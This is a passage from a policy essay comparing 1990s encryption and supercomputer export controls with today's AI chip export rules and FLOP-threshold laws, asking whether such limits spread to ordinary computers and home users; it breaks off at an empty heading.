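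This is the clearest case of scope creep in this history. Rules made to protect foreign intelligence were now being used to get spare keys into commercial products, which would help the police at home. The administration did this openly, and the council's description of the rules as a tool for "influencing" commercial products suggests that they could have been used this way for years. But a company that wanted to sell 56-bit software abroad still had to promise to work on spare keys, which Congress had never required.

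Pressure to relax the controls came from several places. The company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, many of them foreign. Online shopping needed encryption that customers could trust. A National Research Council committee gave the critics respectable support because it had spoken with senior intelligence officials and still favored change. In *NRC Cryptography Report*, the activist Gilmore (1996) posted the committee's recommendations to a mailing list of privacy-minded programmers. The first was that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States, and another was that export controls should be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated".

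The council still thought the controls had been of some use. Many foreign products were poor, and one British program accepted a single-letter key. Few foreign companies built encryption into the word processors and browsers that people used. By holding back American products, the rules had slowed the spread of encryption, though major powers, whose secrets mattered most, wrote their own encryption. The controls had the most effect on ordinary customers who used whatever came with their software.

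The government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products of any key length to most of the world after a single review. It also let programmers publish source code on the internet if they notified the government. Some paperwork and the bans on exports to embargoed countries remained.

### The attacks of 2015

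The weak encryption remained in software for 15 years after the rules ended. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website choose a method that both support. In the 1990s, American websites had to support weak, export-grade methods, or foreign customers could not connect securely. These methods were no longer needed after 2000, but many programmers never removed them.

The 1992 agreement had also capped the numbers that computers use to agree on a key at 512 bits. These numbers are much longer than a 40-bit key because an attacker breaks them by solving a mathematical problem, such as splitting the number into its two prime factors, instead of guessing keys one by one. By 2015 anyone could factor a 512-bit number in a few hours by renting about $100 of computing time.

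In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, and the websites vulnerable to it included the NSA's. An attacker between a browser and a website, for example on a café's wireless network, could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website would then send a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the traffic.

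The Logjam attack followed in May. It forced the same downgrade on a different method of agreeing on keys. The weakness was in the shared rules for setting up connections, so the attack didn't need a bug in the browser. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. They estimated that this calculation exposed about 7% of the million most popular websites.

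Programmers who left dead code in place for 15 years share the blame. Even so, the export rules reduced the security of people who were children when the rules ended. Many of these people were Americans, whom the rules had never covered.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Of the four claims, the case most strongly supports collateral restriction, because it shows that a law can weaken domestic products without mentioning them. Scope creep also happened, through the conditions on export licenses. The evidence on pretext is mixed, because the officials' aim was genuine but their assurances about its limits were unreliable. This suggests asking the sponsors of an AI rule both why they want it and whether they think it could work as proposed.

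The experience with necessary extension is more encouraging than critics usually acknowledge. Officials concluded that voluntary escrow would not work without a mandate, as Doctorow's argument would predict, and asked Congress for one. Congress did not pass it, and the government abandoned its goal instead of extending the rule. But the opponents had powerful allies in software companies and banks, which had a lot of money at stake. A rule that mainly burdened hobbyists might not meet the same resistance.

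The biggest difference between encryption and AI is how easy it is to make another copy. The council noted that officials could control encryption hardware roughly as they controlled traditional weapons, but that one program taken abroad could be copied without limit. Training a frontier model resembles the hardware case because it takes thousands of scarce chips, while Zimmermann needed one ordinary computer. The history of PGP is therefore weak evidence that limits on frontier training must fail. It is much better evidence about open-weight models, because a developer cannot put them on the open internet for Americans alone.

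The commercial pressures also differ. Netscape had little reason to maintain two versions of a cheap browser, but at $40,000 a chip, Nvidia found it worthwhile to make the H800 for China and keep selling the H100 elsewhere. An export rule on AI chips need not weaken the chips sold in the United States the way the 40-bit limit weakened browsers. A security feature built into every chip would be closer to the Netscape case, and Nvidia has cited Clipper as a warning against such a feature.

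The 40-bit limit also shows how outdated a fixed limit can become. Within four years of the agreement, a student could break a 40-bit key with one machine, yet the government kept 40 bits as the standard for easy export until the end of 1996. As computers got faster, products that obeyed the limit protected their users less and less. With a fixed FLOP threshold, faster computers would instead bring more and more developers under the rule.

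## What happened when governments licensed computers by their speed?

For many years the United States required a license to export computers above a certain speed. These controls are the closest precedent for thresholds on AI chips, because officials had to set a threshold for general-purpose machines and then decide what to do when ordinary computers reached it. Critics of AI rules expect such a threshold to end up covering home computers, as the export threshold did for about five months in 1999 before the government raised it.

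### MTOPS and the four tiers

Governments measured a computer's speed by its composite theoretical performance, an estimate of how many operations it could perform each second if its processors ran at full speed. The unit was the MTOPS, one million theoretical operations per second, so a machine rated at 2,000 MTOPS could in theory perform two billion operations per second. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the rating depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and ignored how fast the machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors.

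In January 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) put Western Europe, Japan, Canada and a few other allies in Tier 1, where American companies could sell computers of any speed. Companies needed a license to sell computers above 10,000 MTOPS to Tier 2, which included South Korea, Poland and South Africa. Tier 3 held about 50 countries that worried the United States more, among them China, India, Russia and Israel. Civilian buyers there could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, and military buyers up to 2,000. Tier 4 covered countries the US listed as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, which could buy almost nothing.

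The bureau expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available worldwide within two years, so there was little point in controlling them for longer. It also found that computers at or above 10,000 MTOPS had "a significant number of strategic applications". The rule made exporters keep a record of every computer they shipped that was rated at 2,000 MTOPS or more, including the buyer's name and address and what the computer was for.

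### How the limit rose

Two years before it introduced the tiers, the government set the limit for unlicensed export to most countries at only 260 MTOPS, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1994), the official daily record of new rules. The table compares what buyers in Tier 3 could get without a license after 1996 with what officials and auditors knew or expected of ordinary hardware at the time.

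| Rule took effect | Civilian limit (MTOPS) | Military limit (MTOPS) | Ordinary hardware (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | Up to 7,000 expected to be common within two years |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000, then 6,500 from January 2000 | Up to 6,500 already too common to control |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500, then 12,500 from August 2000 | Up to 12,500 widely available |
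| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Fastest mass-market chip 3,000–4,000; eight-chip computer of 26,000 expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | New chip of about 6,100; linked ordinary computers up to 70,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 32-chip server near 190,000, from one company |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new measure) | Same | Fast server chip expected by end of 2007, about 0.04 weighted teraflops |

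According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), presidents revised the limits seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising them almost a thousandfold. From 1999 the policy was to review them every six months. The changes in the March 2000 Federal Register notice (Federal Register, 2000), and those that followed, relied on what manufacturers said they would soon sell. Officials chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, for instance, because they expected 26,000 MTOPS computers to be common within months.

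The Bureau of Export Administration removed the separate military limit in October 2000. That limit was based on the idea that a computer with eight processors was harder to get or assemble than one with four, and the bureau concluded in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) that this was no longer true. Three months later, in *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), the bureau tripled the remaining limit, partly because buyers could link many personal computers together. It raised the limit to 190,000 the following year (Bureau of Export Administration, 2002).

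### The Power Mac G4 and the PlayStation 2

Apple announced the Power Mac G4 in late August 1999 and advertised it as a supercomputer. A television commercial showed it surrounded by tanks and joked that the government had classified it as a weapon. The export rules had dropped the word "supercomputer" in 1996 and treated computers as goods with both civilian and military uses, not as munitions. But the joke had some basis, because the G4 was rated above 2,000 MTOPS.

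The government had already decided that this number was too low. Four weeks earlier, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) had declared computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less "uncontrollable" because they were so widely available. But a 1997 law required the government to wait about six months after reporting to Congress before raising the level at which exporters had to give advance notice, so the 2,000 MTOPS level stayed in force until January 23, 2000.

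In the meantime, a company that wanted to sell a G4 to a civilian in China or India had to send the Commerce Department a form and wait 10 days to see whether any agency objected. The government estimated that the form would take 45 minutes to fill in. Selling to a military buyer there required a license. Americans could buy a G4 like any other computer, and Apple could ship it to Western Europe and Japan without a license. After January, a single-processor G4 was well below the new level of 6,500, since even in August 2000 no mass-market chip exceeded 4,000.

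Japan had a similar problem a few months later. Sony began selling the PlayStation 2 there in March 2000, and in April the trade ministry required permission to export it, reportedly because its graphics hardware was fast enough to help guide a missile. The control applied only to exports, so nobody in Japan needed permission to own or use one. Sony still launched the console in the United States that October.

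Both cases are good evidence that a performance limit can unintentionally cover a consumer product. Because the burden fell on exporters and was fairly light, the cases do little to show that such limits stop people from using ordinary computers.

The rules interfered more with foreign owners of somewhat faster machines. Under the January 2001 rule, someone who bought an American computer above 6,500 MTOPS without a license could not transfer it to another country without US authorization. The owner also had to keep citizens of seven countries, including Cuba and Iran, from using it, even remotely. Certain commercial buyers only had to keep those people from programming it. That restriction is close to Doctorow's worry, because it treats the freedom to run new programs as the danger. A new mass-market chip was rated at about 6,100 MTOPS by then, so a workstation with two of them would probably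 have exceeded the threshold.

The U.S. government could set conditions on where a licensed computer was kept and what it was used for, but these were hard to enforce. American officials were supposed to visit the buyers, but the Chinese government decided when they could come, and by January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding.

### The lowest speed that can be controlled

Two Stanford University studies supplied much of the theory behind the revisions. Seymour Goodman and Peter Wolcott worked on both, with Burkhart on the first in 1995 and with Patrick Homer on the second in 1998. They argued that governments cannot control computers below a certain speed, because those computers are too cheap, too numerous and too easy to move or upgrade to track. The lowest speed that governments can control rises every year as chips improve.

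A speed threshold for licensing computers is useful only if it lies between the speed of the fastest computer that everyone can get and the speed of the slowest one that can do the dangerous work. A lower threshold burdens honest sellers without keeping computers from anyone, and a higher one lets people buy computers that can do the dangerous work without a license.

The 1998 study had identified 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000. By 2000, the limit for China and Russia had risen from 20,000 to 28,000, so those 47 uses could run on computers that needed no license. A computer of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the US Defense Department's own computing needs.

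The evidence for the theory was limited. The 1995 study was key to the decision to loosen the rules, but *Export Controls*, GAO's 1998 review, found two significant limitations in it. The study's principal author and Defense Department officials told GAO that nobody had assessed what particular countries could do with faster computers. The second study asked the national security agencies about this and reported that it had "received few answers".

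### Linking small computers together

In December 2000 the auditors concluded that the whole system was "ineffective" because it controlled individual machines. People had linked ordinary computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of 28,000, using parts anyone could buy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, said in an analysis that ignoring such clusters created "a false sense of security". An Indian computing center that the United States suspected of helping weapons programs was advertising its own cluster design.

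It is less clear how well the clusters worked. Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to run, because without a manufacturer's software people had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. In October 2001 the Defense Department concluded that a cluster did not match a single computer with the same rating. The State Department still thought that clusters had made effective control impossible.

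When the limit rose again, the auditors used this weakness to argue for caution, objecting in 2002 that the new limit would let countries buy fast computers they had struggled to build. This objection is hard to reconcile with their finding two years earlier, because if clusters were a poor substitute, the old limit had been doing some good, at least against countries without much expertise.

Their 2000 report also listed 12 ideas for fixing the system. One was to tie the limit to a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so that the limit would rise automatically and stay far above ordinary machines. Another was to attach a monitoring device to each exported computer. Officials and computer companies replied that the device could not show how the computer was being used, that an unsupervised owner could tamper with it, and that foreign customers might stop buying American computers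 to protect their privacy.

### The new measure of 2006

The government kept the old rating until 2006, by which time it had become misleading. Ordinary processors had gained instructions for sound and video that performed many small calculations at once, and these could cause the rating to overstate a cheap computer's power for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the earlier measure with "adjusted peak performance". This counts only 64-bit floating-point operations, in trillions per second. The count is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were typical of specialized supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others. A limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops thus allowed ordinary processors 2.5 trillion operations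 per second, but vector processors only about 0.83 trillion. Reaching the limit would have taken about 20 of the fast server chips expected by the end of 2007.

The change helped owners of ordinary machines, through better measurement as well as a higher threshold. The bureau expected "less burden on individual users of personal computers", who had been asking what the rules meant for them. In saying so, it officially admitted that controls on supercomputers had become a nuisance for people with PCs. Current US rules on AI chips use yet another measure.

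### Why the number went up

Critics are right that a fixed speed threshold eventually covers ordinary computers. The G4 exceeded the threshold because chips improved faster than the government could complete a six-month waiting period. But in this case officials repeatedly gave up their new power over ordinary computers, contrary to the critics' usual prediction that they would keep it. The government's own auditors complained that officials were giving it up too fast.

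The main reason for raising the limit seems to have been commercial. The 2002 increase began with a letter from a computer industry group. Companies told officials that computers near 190,000 MTOPS would flood the market early that year, that China was the important long-term customer, and that foreign competitors would take the business if the limit stayed at 85,000. But when GAO checked with the 10 manufacturers named in the President's report, only one was making such a computer. Exporters had applied for just 16 licenses at or above 85,000 MTOPS in 2001, and the government had approved 15. Defense officials admitted that the new level was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, rather than on military uses.

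The limit for terrorism-list countries stayed low. In 2006, this separate control still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a 1980s processor, so it covered practically any computer on sale. The United States wanted to deny those countries computers in general, and American companies had little business there to lose. This suggests that thresholds rise because somebody with influence is losing sales. Hobbyists who wanted to train models at home would have much less influence than the computer industry did.

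### A danger that stays the same while computers get faster

Raising the limit was easier because part of the United States' aim was to stay ahead of its rivals, and it could let them have older computers as long as its own were faster. If the danger came from a fixed capability, such as designing a particular weapon, a higher limit would let more people have that capability.

Some of the danger in the 1990s was of this kind, and the limit rose anyway. In 1996 officials judged that computers of 10,000 MTOPS and above had many strategic uses. In 2001 the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads concluded that an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's weapon designers. By that year, commercial pressure had pushed the limit so high that China could buy computers of 85,000 MTOPS without a license.

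Officials could raise the limit partly because they could tolerate the danger. China already had nuclear weapons, and the President argued in his reports that using computers for military work took much more than hardware. A government that believed a certain amount of computing could let a small group kill millions would find it much harder to raise the limit past that amount. It might even have to lower the limit, since better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given AI capability. Chipmakers would presumably still lobby for a higher limit, but officials would be weighing lost sales against a worse harm.

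Goodman and Wolcott's gap closes once ordinary computers are fast enough for the dangerous job. After that, any limit that stops the job also restricts ordinary computers. In controlling high-performance computers, the government chose to leave ordinary ones alone and accepted that its rivals would get the capability.

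## Have export controls on AI chips reached ordinary computers?

The United States began restricting exports of fast AI chips in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which gave an example to people who expected AI rules to spread to home computers. The controls have expanded much further since then, but mostly to cover data centers and the companies that rent computing from them.

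### How the government rates a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, lists AI chips under an entry called 3A090. The main test is a rating called total processing performance, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

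MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps (the building blocks of matrix multiplication) a chip can perform each second. The formula doubles this number because manufacturers count each step as two operations. The bit length is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives much the same rating for both. If the ratings differ, the highest counts.

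Nvidia's data sheet for the main version of the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, counting each multiply-and-add step as two operations. But that figure applies only when the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zero. The rule excludes the gain from this shortcut, so the relevant figure is 1,979. Multiplying it by 8 gives a rating of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest controls begin.

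A chip rated below 4,800 can still need a license if it packs a lot of performance into a small area. Otherwise, buyers could get around the limit with a larger number of smaller chips. The bureau calculates a chip's "performance density" by dividing its rating by its area in square millimeters. A chip rated at 1,600 or more falls under the strictest controls if its density is at least 5.92.

This second test could have affected gamers, because gaming chips are dense too. By Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 4080, the next card down from the 4090, has a rating of about 3,100 and a chip area of 379 square millimeters, so its density is about 8.2, well over the limit. The 4080 was not covered because the bureau excluded chips rated below 4,800 and "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". The bureau said it did not want the entry to cover more and more of these chips over time.

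### Why the RTX 4090 crossed the line

The exclusion didn't cover the RTX 4090. Nvidia lists its speed as 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second without the shortcut, which gives it a rating of about 5,300. By that rating it is a third as fast as an H100, which probably overstates its relative performance because the formula leaves out memory and the links between chips.

Nvidia's 4090 gaming card had gone on sale in 2022 and hadn't changed. The 2022 rule also had a threshold of 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, which no gaming card could do. Nvidia got around that rule by giving its H800 chip slower links. The bureau then concluded that chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it dropped the condition on links. The change was meant to cover chips like the H800 but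 also covered the 4090, which is a fairly clear case of collateral restriction.

The bureau had anticipated the problem and wrote a license exception for "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities" (integrated circuits, or chips). A company that wanted to send 4090s to a civilian buyer in China could notify the bureau and wait 25 days for an objection, instead of applying for a license that the bureau would probably refuse.

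Nvidia made a slower card for China anyway. The RTX 4090 D has 14,592 processing cores, 11% fewer than the original, which lowers its rating to about 4,700. For the next generation, in 2025, Nvidia kept the cores and slowed the AI work instead. Its specifications for the Chinese RTX 5090 D list the same number of cores and amount of memory as the ordinary 5090, but 2,375 trillion AI operations per second instead of 3,352. Without the shortcut, and at 4 bits per operation, that gives a rating of 4,750. Nvidia could therefore slow a card's AI work while leaving most of its gaming hardware alone, as Ning and Wentzlaff had proposed, though this doesn't show how well such a limit would withstand attempts to remove it.

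The controls restricted buyers in China and other listed countries, and the companies that sold to them. An American could buy a 4090, run anything on it and sell it to a neighbor without telling anyone. But selling it to someone in China would be an export, and the usual exemption for low-value shipments doesn't apply to these chips.

Some parts of the control list cover ordinary computers. One entry with a lower threshold includes any chip that performs at least 8 trillion operations per second, and Apple has advertised phones faster than that since 2020. The stated reason for this control is terrorism, so it mainly affects exports to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea, as did the very low limit in the older computer rules. In 2023 the bureau made the entry eligible for an existing exception for consumer communication devices. By then, the threshold for whole computers had risen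 from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 70.

### How long the gaming exemption can last

The exemption depends partly on what a chip's maker says it is for. Nothing physical stops a buyer from filling a data center with gaming cards. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked at how far China could get by doing this. (GPUs are graphics processors.)

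IAPS found that Chinese buyers were probably already using American gaming cards for small and medium-sized AI jobs. Chinese workshops were reportedly fitting the cards with better memory or reshaping them for data centers. IAPS then simulated a determined effort to stockpile cards through 2035. Buyers could end up with hundreds of thousands, or even millions, though better enforcement would cut the number to about a third of that. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar.

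The simulated stockpile came to only a fifth or less of the computing power that IAPS expected from China's own AI chips. IAPS also expected data-center chips to train large models about three times faster than gaming cards in 2025 and five times faster in 2035. These forecasts predate OpenAI's release of GPT-5 and depend heavily on how many chips China manages to make.

IAPS advised the bureau to keep the distinction between data-center and consumer chips "for now", because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around. It wanted the bureau to find such a definition eventually, and to refuse the license exception for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI jobs. It also suggested that manufacturers void the warranties of cards they suspect have been used in data centers in countries such as China.

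This is an early stage of necessary extension. IAPS did not appear interested in restricting gamers, but the exemption makes sense only while gaming cards remain poor substitutes for AI chips. Manufacturers have a reason to keep them that way, since a company that can use cheap gaming cards won't buy expensive data-center ones. But IAPS warned that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only chips American companies could sell in China.

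Congress may strengthen the exemption. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill from three Republicans and three Democrats, would require a license for every AI chip sold to China and a few other countries, and would prohibit the fastest ones. It excludes ordinary central processors, as well as chips and products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", however fast they are. The RTX 4090 would therefore fall outside the bill, although the existing rules would still cover it. Two years after a required strategy report, officials could consult Congress and then change the bill's technical limits by notice. This doesn't seem to let them change the exclusion, because it is not a technical limit.

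The bill's sponsors left gaming cards out even though they want much tougher controls on China than the administration does. In early December 2026, Congress was considering adding stricter chip controls to its annual defense bill, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

### How the controls grew

The rules have changed almost every year, and not always in the same direction:

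| Date | What changed | Wider or narrower |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for fast chips with fast links, mainly for China | New control |
| November 2023 | No condition on links; density test; longer list of countries; Chinese companies covered wherever they operate | Wider by chip, country and customer |
| January 2025 | Licenses worldwide; control on the weights of some unpublished models | Wider by country, and extended from chips to models; withdrawn before companies had to comply |
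| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for some fast chips to China, with conditions | Looser by chip; new conditions on customers and use |
| July 2026 | License-free chips for the UAE government and approved companies | Narrower by country and customer |
| November 2026 | Licenses for chips used to give Chinese companies large amounts of remote computing; five more countries | Wider by use and country |

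The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the first controls by citing China's efforts to modernize its military. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) noted that these controls applied only to exports to China and other highly controlled countries. Chinese companies then bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and used data centers abroad, and the bureau cited both as reasons for extending the controls to more countries and customers in 2023.

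The January 2025 "diffusion rule", issued in the Biden administration's last days, was by far the broadest of the export controls. It would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country. The Bureau of Industry and Security also created an export control entry for the weights of certain advanced models, but it covered only closed models, so those that people download and run at home were not affected. In some cases, cloud companies were supposed to ask whether a customer planned to send a trained model abroad, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

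Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The announcement left some confusion about which older requirements still applied. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to issue guidance reminding exporters that they still needed licenses to sell to Chinese companies operating in other countries.

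The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules for exports to China in January. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse a license, but it now considers each application on its merits if the chip's performance rating is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies; it has the same processor as the H100 but better memory.

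Under the license conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers under a know-your-customer rule, and the exporter must give the bureau a list of remote users from China, Russia and several other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may share model weights trained on them with anyone not named in the license unless the bureau agrees.

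In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there access to advanced chips without a license.

### Renting instead of buying

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an AI chip could legally rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows that position considerably.

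Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers working as a single network count as one. By the rating worked out above, the threshold equals about 760 H100s, which would cost some $30 million at Alexander's price, or about 2,300 RTX 4090s, so nobody would rent that much by accident.

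The rule also applies to changes in use. A data center in Malaysia that bought its chips for local customers may need a license before it takes on a large Chinese one. Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". They will probably have to ask many customers, including small ones, where their parent companies are based, because they can't otherwise tell whether the total is over the threshold.

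The same rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. It restored license requirements for the countries on the 2023 list and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted American companies operating in those five.

### Is this scope creep?

Export controls on AI chips have mostly not reached ordinary computers. Most of the changes to the controls served their original purpose of keeping advanced computing from China. The government restricted fast chips, so Nvidia slowed the links between its chips, and Chinese companies turned to subsidiaries and rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the agency's aim as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions. This pattern fits a necessary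 extension of the controls better than a pretext for restricting general-purpose computing, and Doctorow's description of limits that keep growing because they don't quite work is a fair account of it.

One part of the January 2026 rule looks more like scope creep. Exporters have to show that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order, and that China will receive no more than half as much computing power from a given chip as American customers have. A control meant to keep chips from a foreign military now also gives American buyers priority. The bureau has a case for calling this a matter of national security, since the aim is to stay ahead of China. But officials did something similar in 1996, when they used encryption licenses to promote key escrow, adding a new goal to a permission that companies already needed.

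The conditions on use may matter more in the long run. The 2022 rule required exporters to know what a chip was and where it was going. By late 2026 they might also need to know who rents it, who owns the renter and who receives any model trained on it. This supports thedavidsj's argument that tight control of a general-purpose chip means looking at what its users do. The government can also make such changes quickly, because export law exempts the bureau from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first. The November rule took effect on the day it was published.

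China is moving in a similar direction. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, so it is in one way broader than the American rules, which no longer list model weights. But it leaves out access through websites and apps, roughly the kind of remote use that Washington has just begun to restrict. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so a model that someone has already downloaded would be unaffected.

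### What changes for people in the United States

None of these rules requires an American to have a license to buy, own or use a chip in the United States, whether a gaming card or an H100. The exporter of an H200 has to tell the government how many of those chips it has sold to American customers, but not who bought them. The law behind the controls authorizes the bureau to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. Requiring Americans to have a license to own a fast computer, or requiring every chip to report its location, would need a different law.

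The indirect effects are harder to measure. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that companies unfamiliar with its details, many of them small or medium-sized, might "over-comply" by holding back legitimate exports. The bureau disagreed that the rules were so hard to understand, but it simplified some of them. American gamers seem to have lost no performance. Nvidia kept selling the full RTX 4090 in the United States and made a slower version for China, whereas in the 1990s many Americans ended up with export-grade browsers because the weaker version was easier to get.

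The controls could affect home users through the models they run. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and the controls aim to limit the computing power available to those companies. The January 2026 condition on model weights could have a more direct effect. Read literally, it would prevent a company that rents H200s in China from publishing a model trained on them, since publication passes the weights to everyone. It is unclear whether the bureau would apply the condition this way, because published software normally falls outside the export rules. If it did, Americans could still run whatever they liked on their own computers, but they would have fewer strong models to choose from.

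## Do laws on training advanced AI reach small developers and home users?

California, New York and the European Union regulate some AI models based on how much computation was used to train them. These laws do not require anyone to get permission to buy a chip. They impose duties on developers once a training run exceeds a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), so the effect on small developers depends on how high that number is and who can change it.

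None of the three laws requires anything of a person who runs a model at home for private use, but the EU's lower threshold covers some small developers. California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closest to what the critics worry about.

| Law | Training compute (FLOP) | Money test | Who can change the FLOP figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ | Training cost over $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
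| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | The legislature |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | The legislature, though a state department has broad power to write rules |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10²³ | None | The European Commission, by revising its guidelines |
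| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Over 10²⁵ | None | The Commission, unless the Parliament or member states object |

### How long a small developer would need

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has a theoretical speed of about 210 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and an H100 about 990 trillion. Training programs rarely keep a chip fully busy. At 40% efficiency, the gaming card performs about 8 × 10¹³ useful operations per second and the H100 about 4 × 10¹⁴. Dividing each threshold by these speeds gives the time needed to reach it:

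| Threshold (FLOP) | One gaming card | University cluster of 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 40 years | 45 days |
| 10²⁵ | 4,000 years | 12 years |
| 10²⁶ | 40,000 years | 124 years |

The figures overstate what the gaming card can do, because it has too little memory to train most models of this size. The university could cross the EU's lower threshold in a summer. Renting 64 H100s for 45 days at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $210,000, which a large research grant or a modest startup could cover.

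If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years, a cluster of the same price could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a single year about seven years from now, and 10²⁶ in about fourteen. A gaming card couldn't reach even 10²³ in a year until about eleven years from now. A fixed FLOP threshold would therefore apply to universities long before hobbyists. Falling chip prices affect the dollar thresholds in the American laws less, because a hobbyist with cheaper chips still wouldn't have $500 million in revenue.

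### SB 1047 and the argument about precedent

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of covered models to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) would have taken on the same duties only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the university cluster 37 years.

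Writers at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation of new technology, objected that the bill would set a precedent for regulating any amount of computing. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, answered critics of its reach by pointing to the $100 million test, which excluded startups and hobbyists.

The final text supports Wiener on what the bill itself would have done. A state agency could have revised the FLOP threshold every year, but the statute set the dollar thresholds, which could rise only with inflation. However low the agency set the FLOP threshold, the bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune from a covered model.

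Earlier drafts had no dollar test and also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. As algorithms improved, the performance clause would have covered cheaper and cheaper training runs. Legislators removed it before the final vote.

But the dollar test doesn't answer the objection about precedent, which is mostly about what later legislatures will do. Newsom's veto message gives that objection some support. He argued, in part, that the bill was too narrow because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous.

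### Customer checks and the off switch

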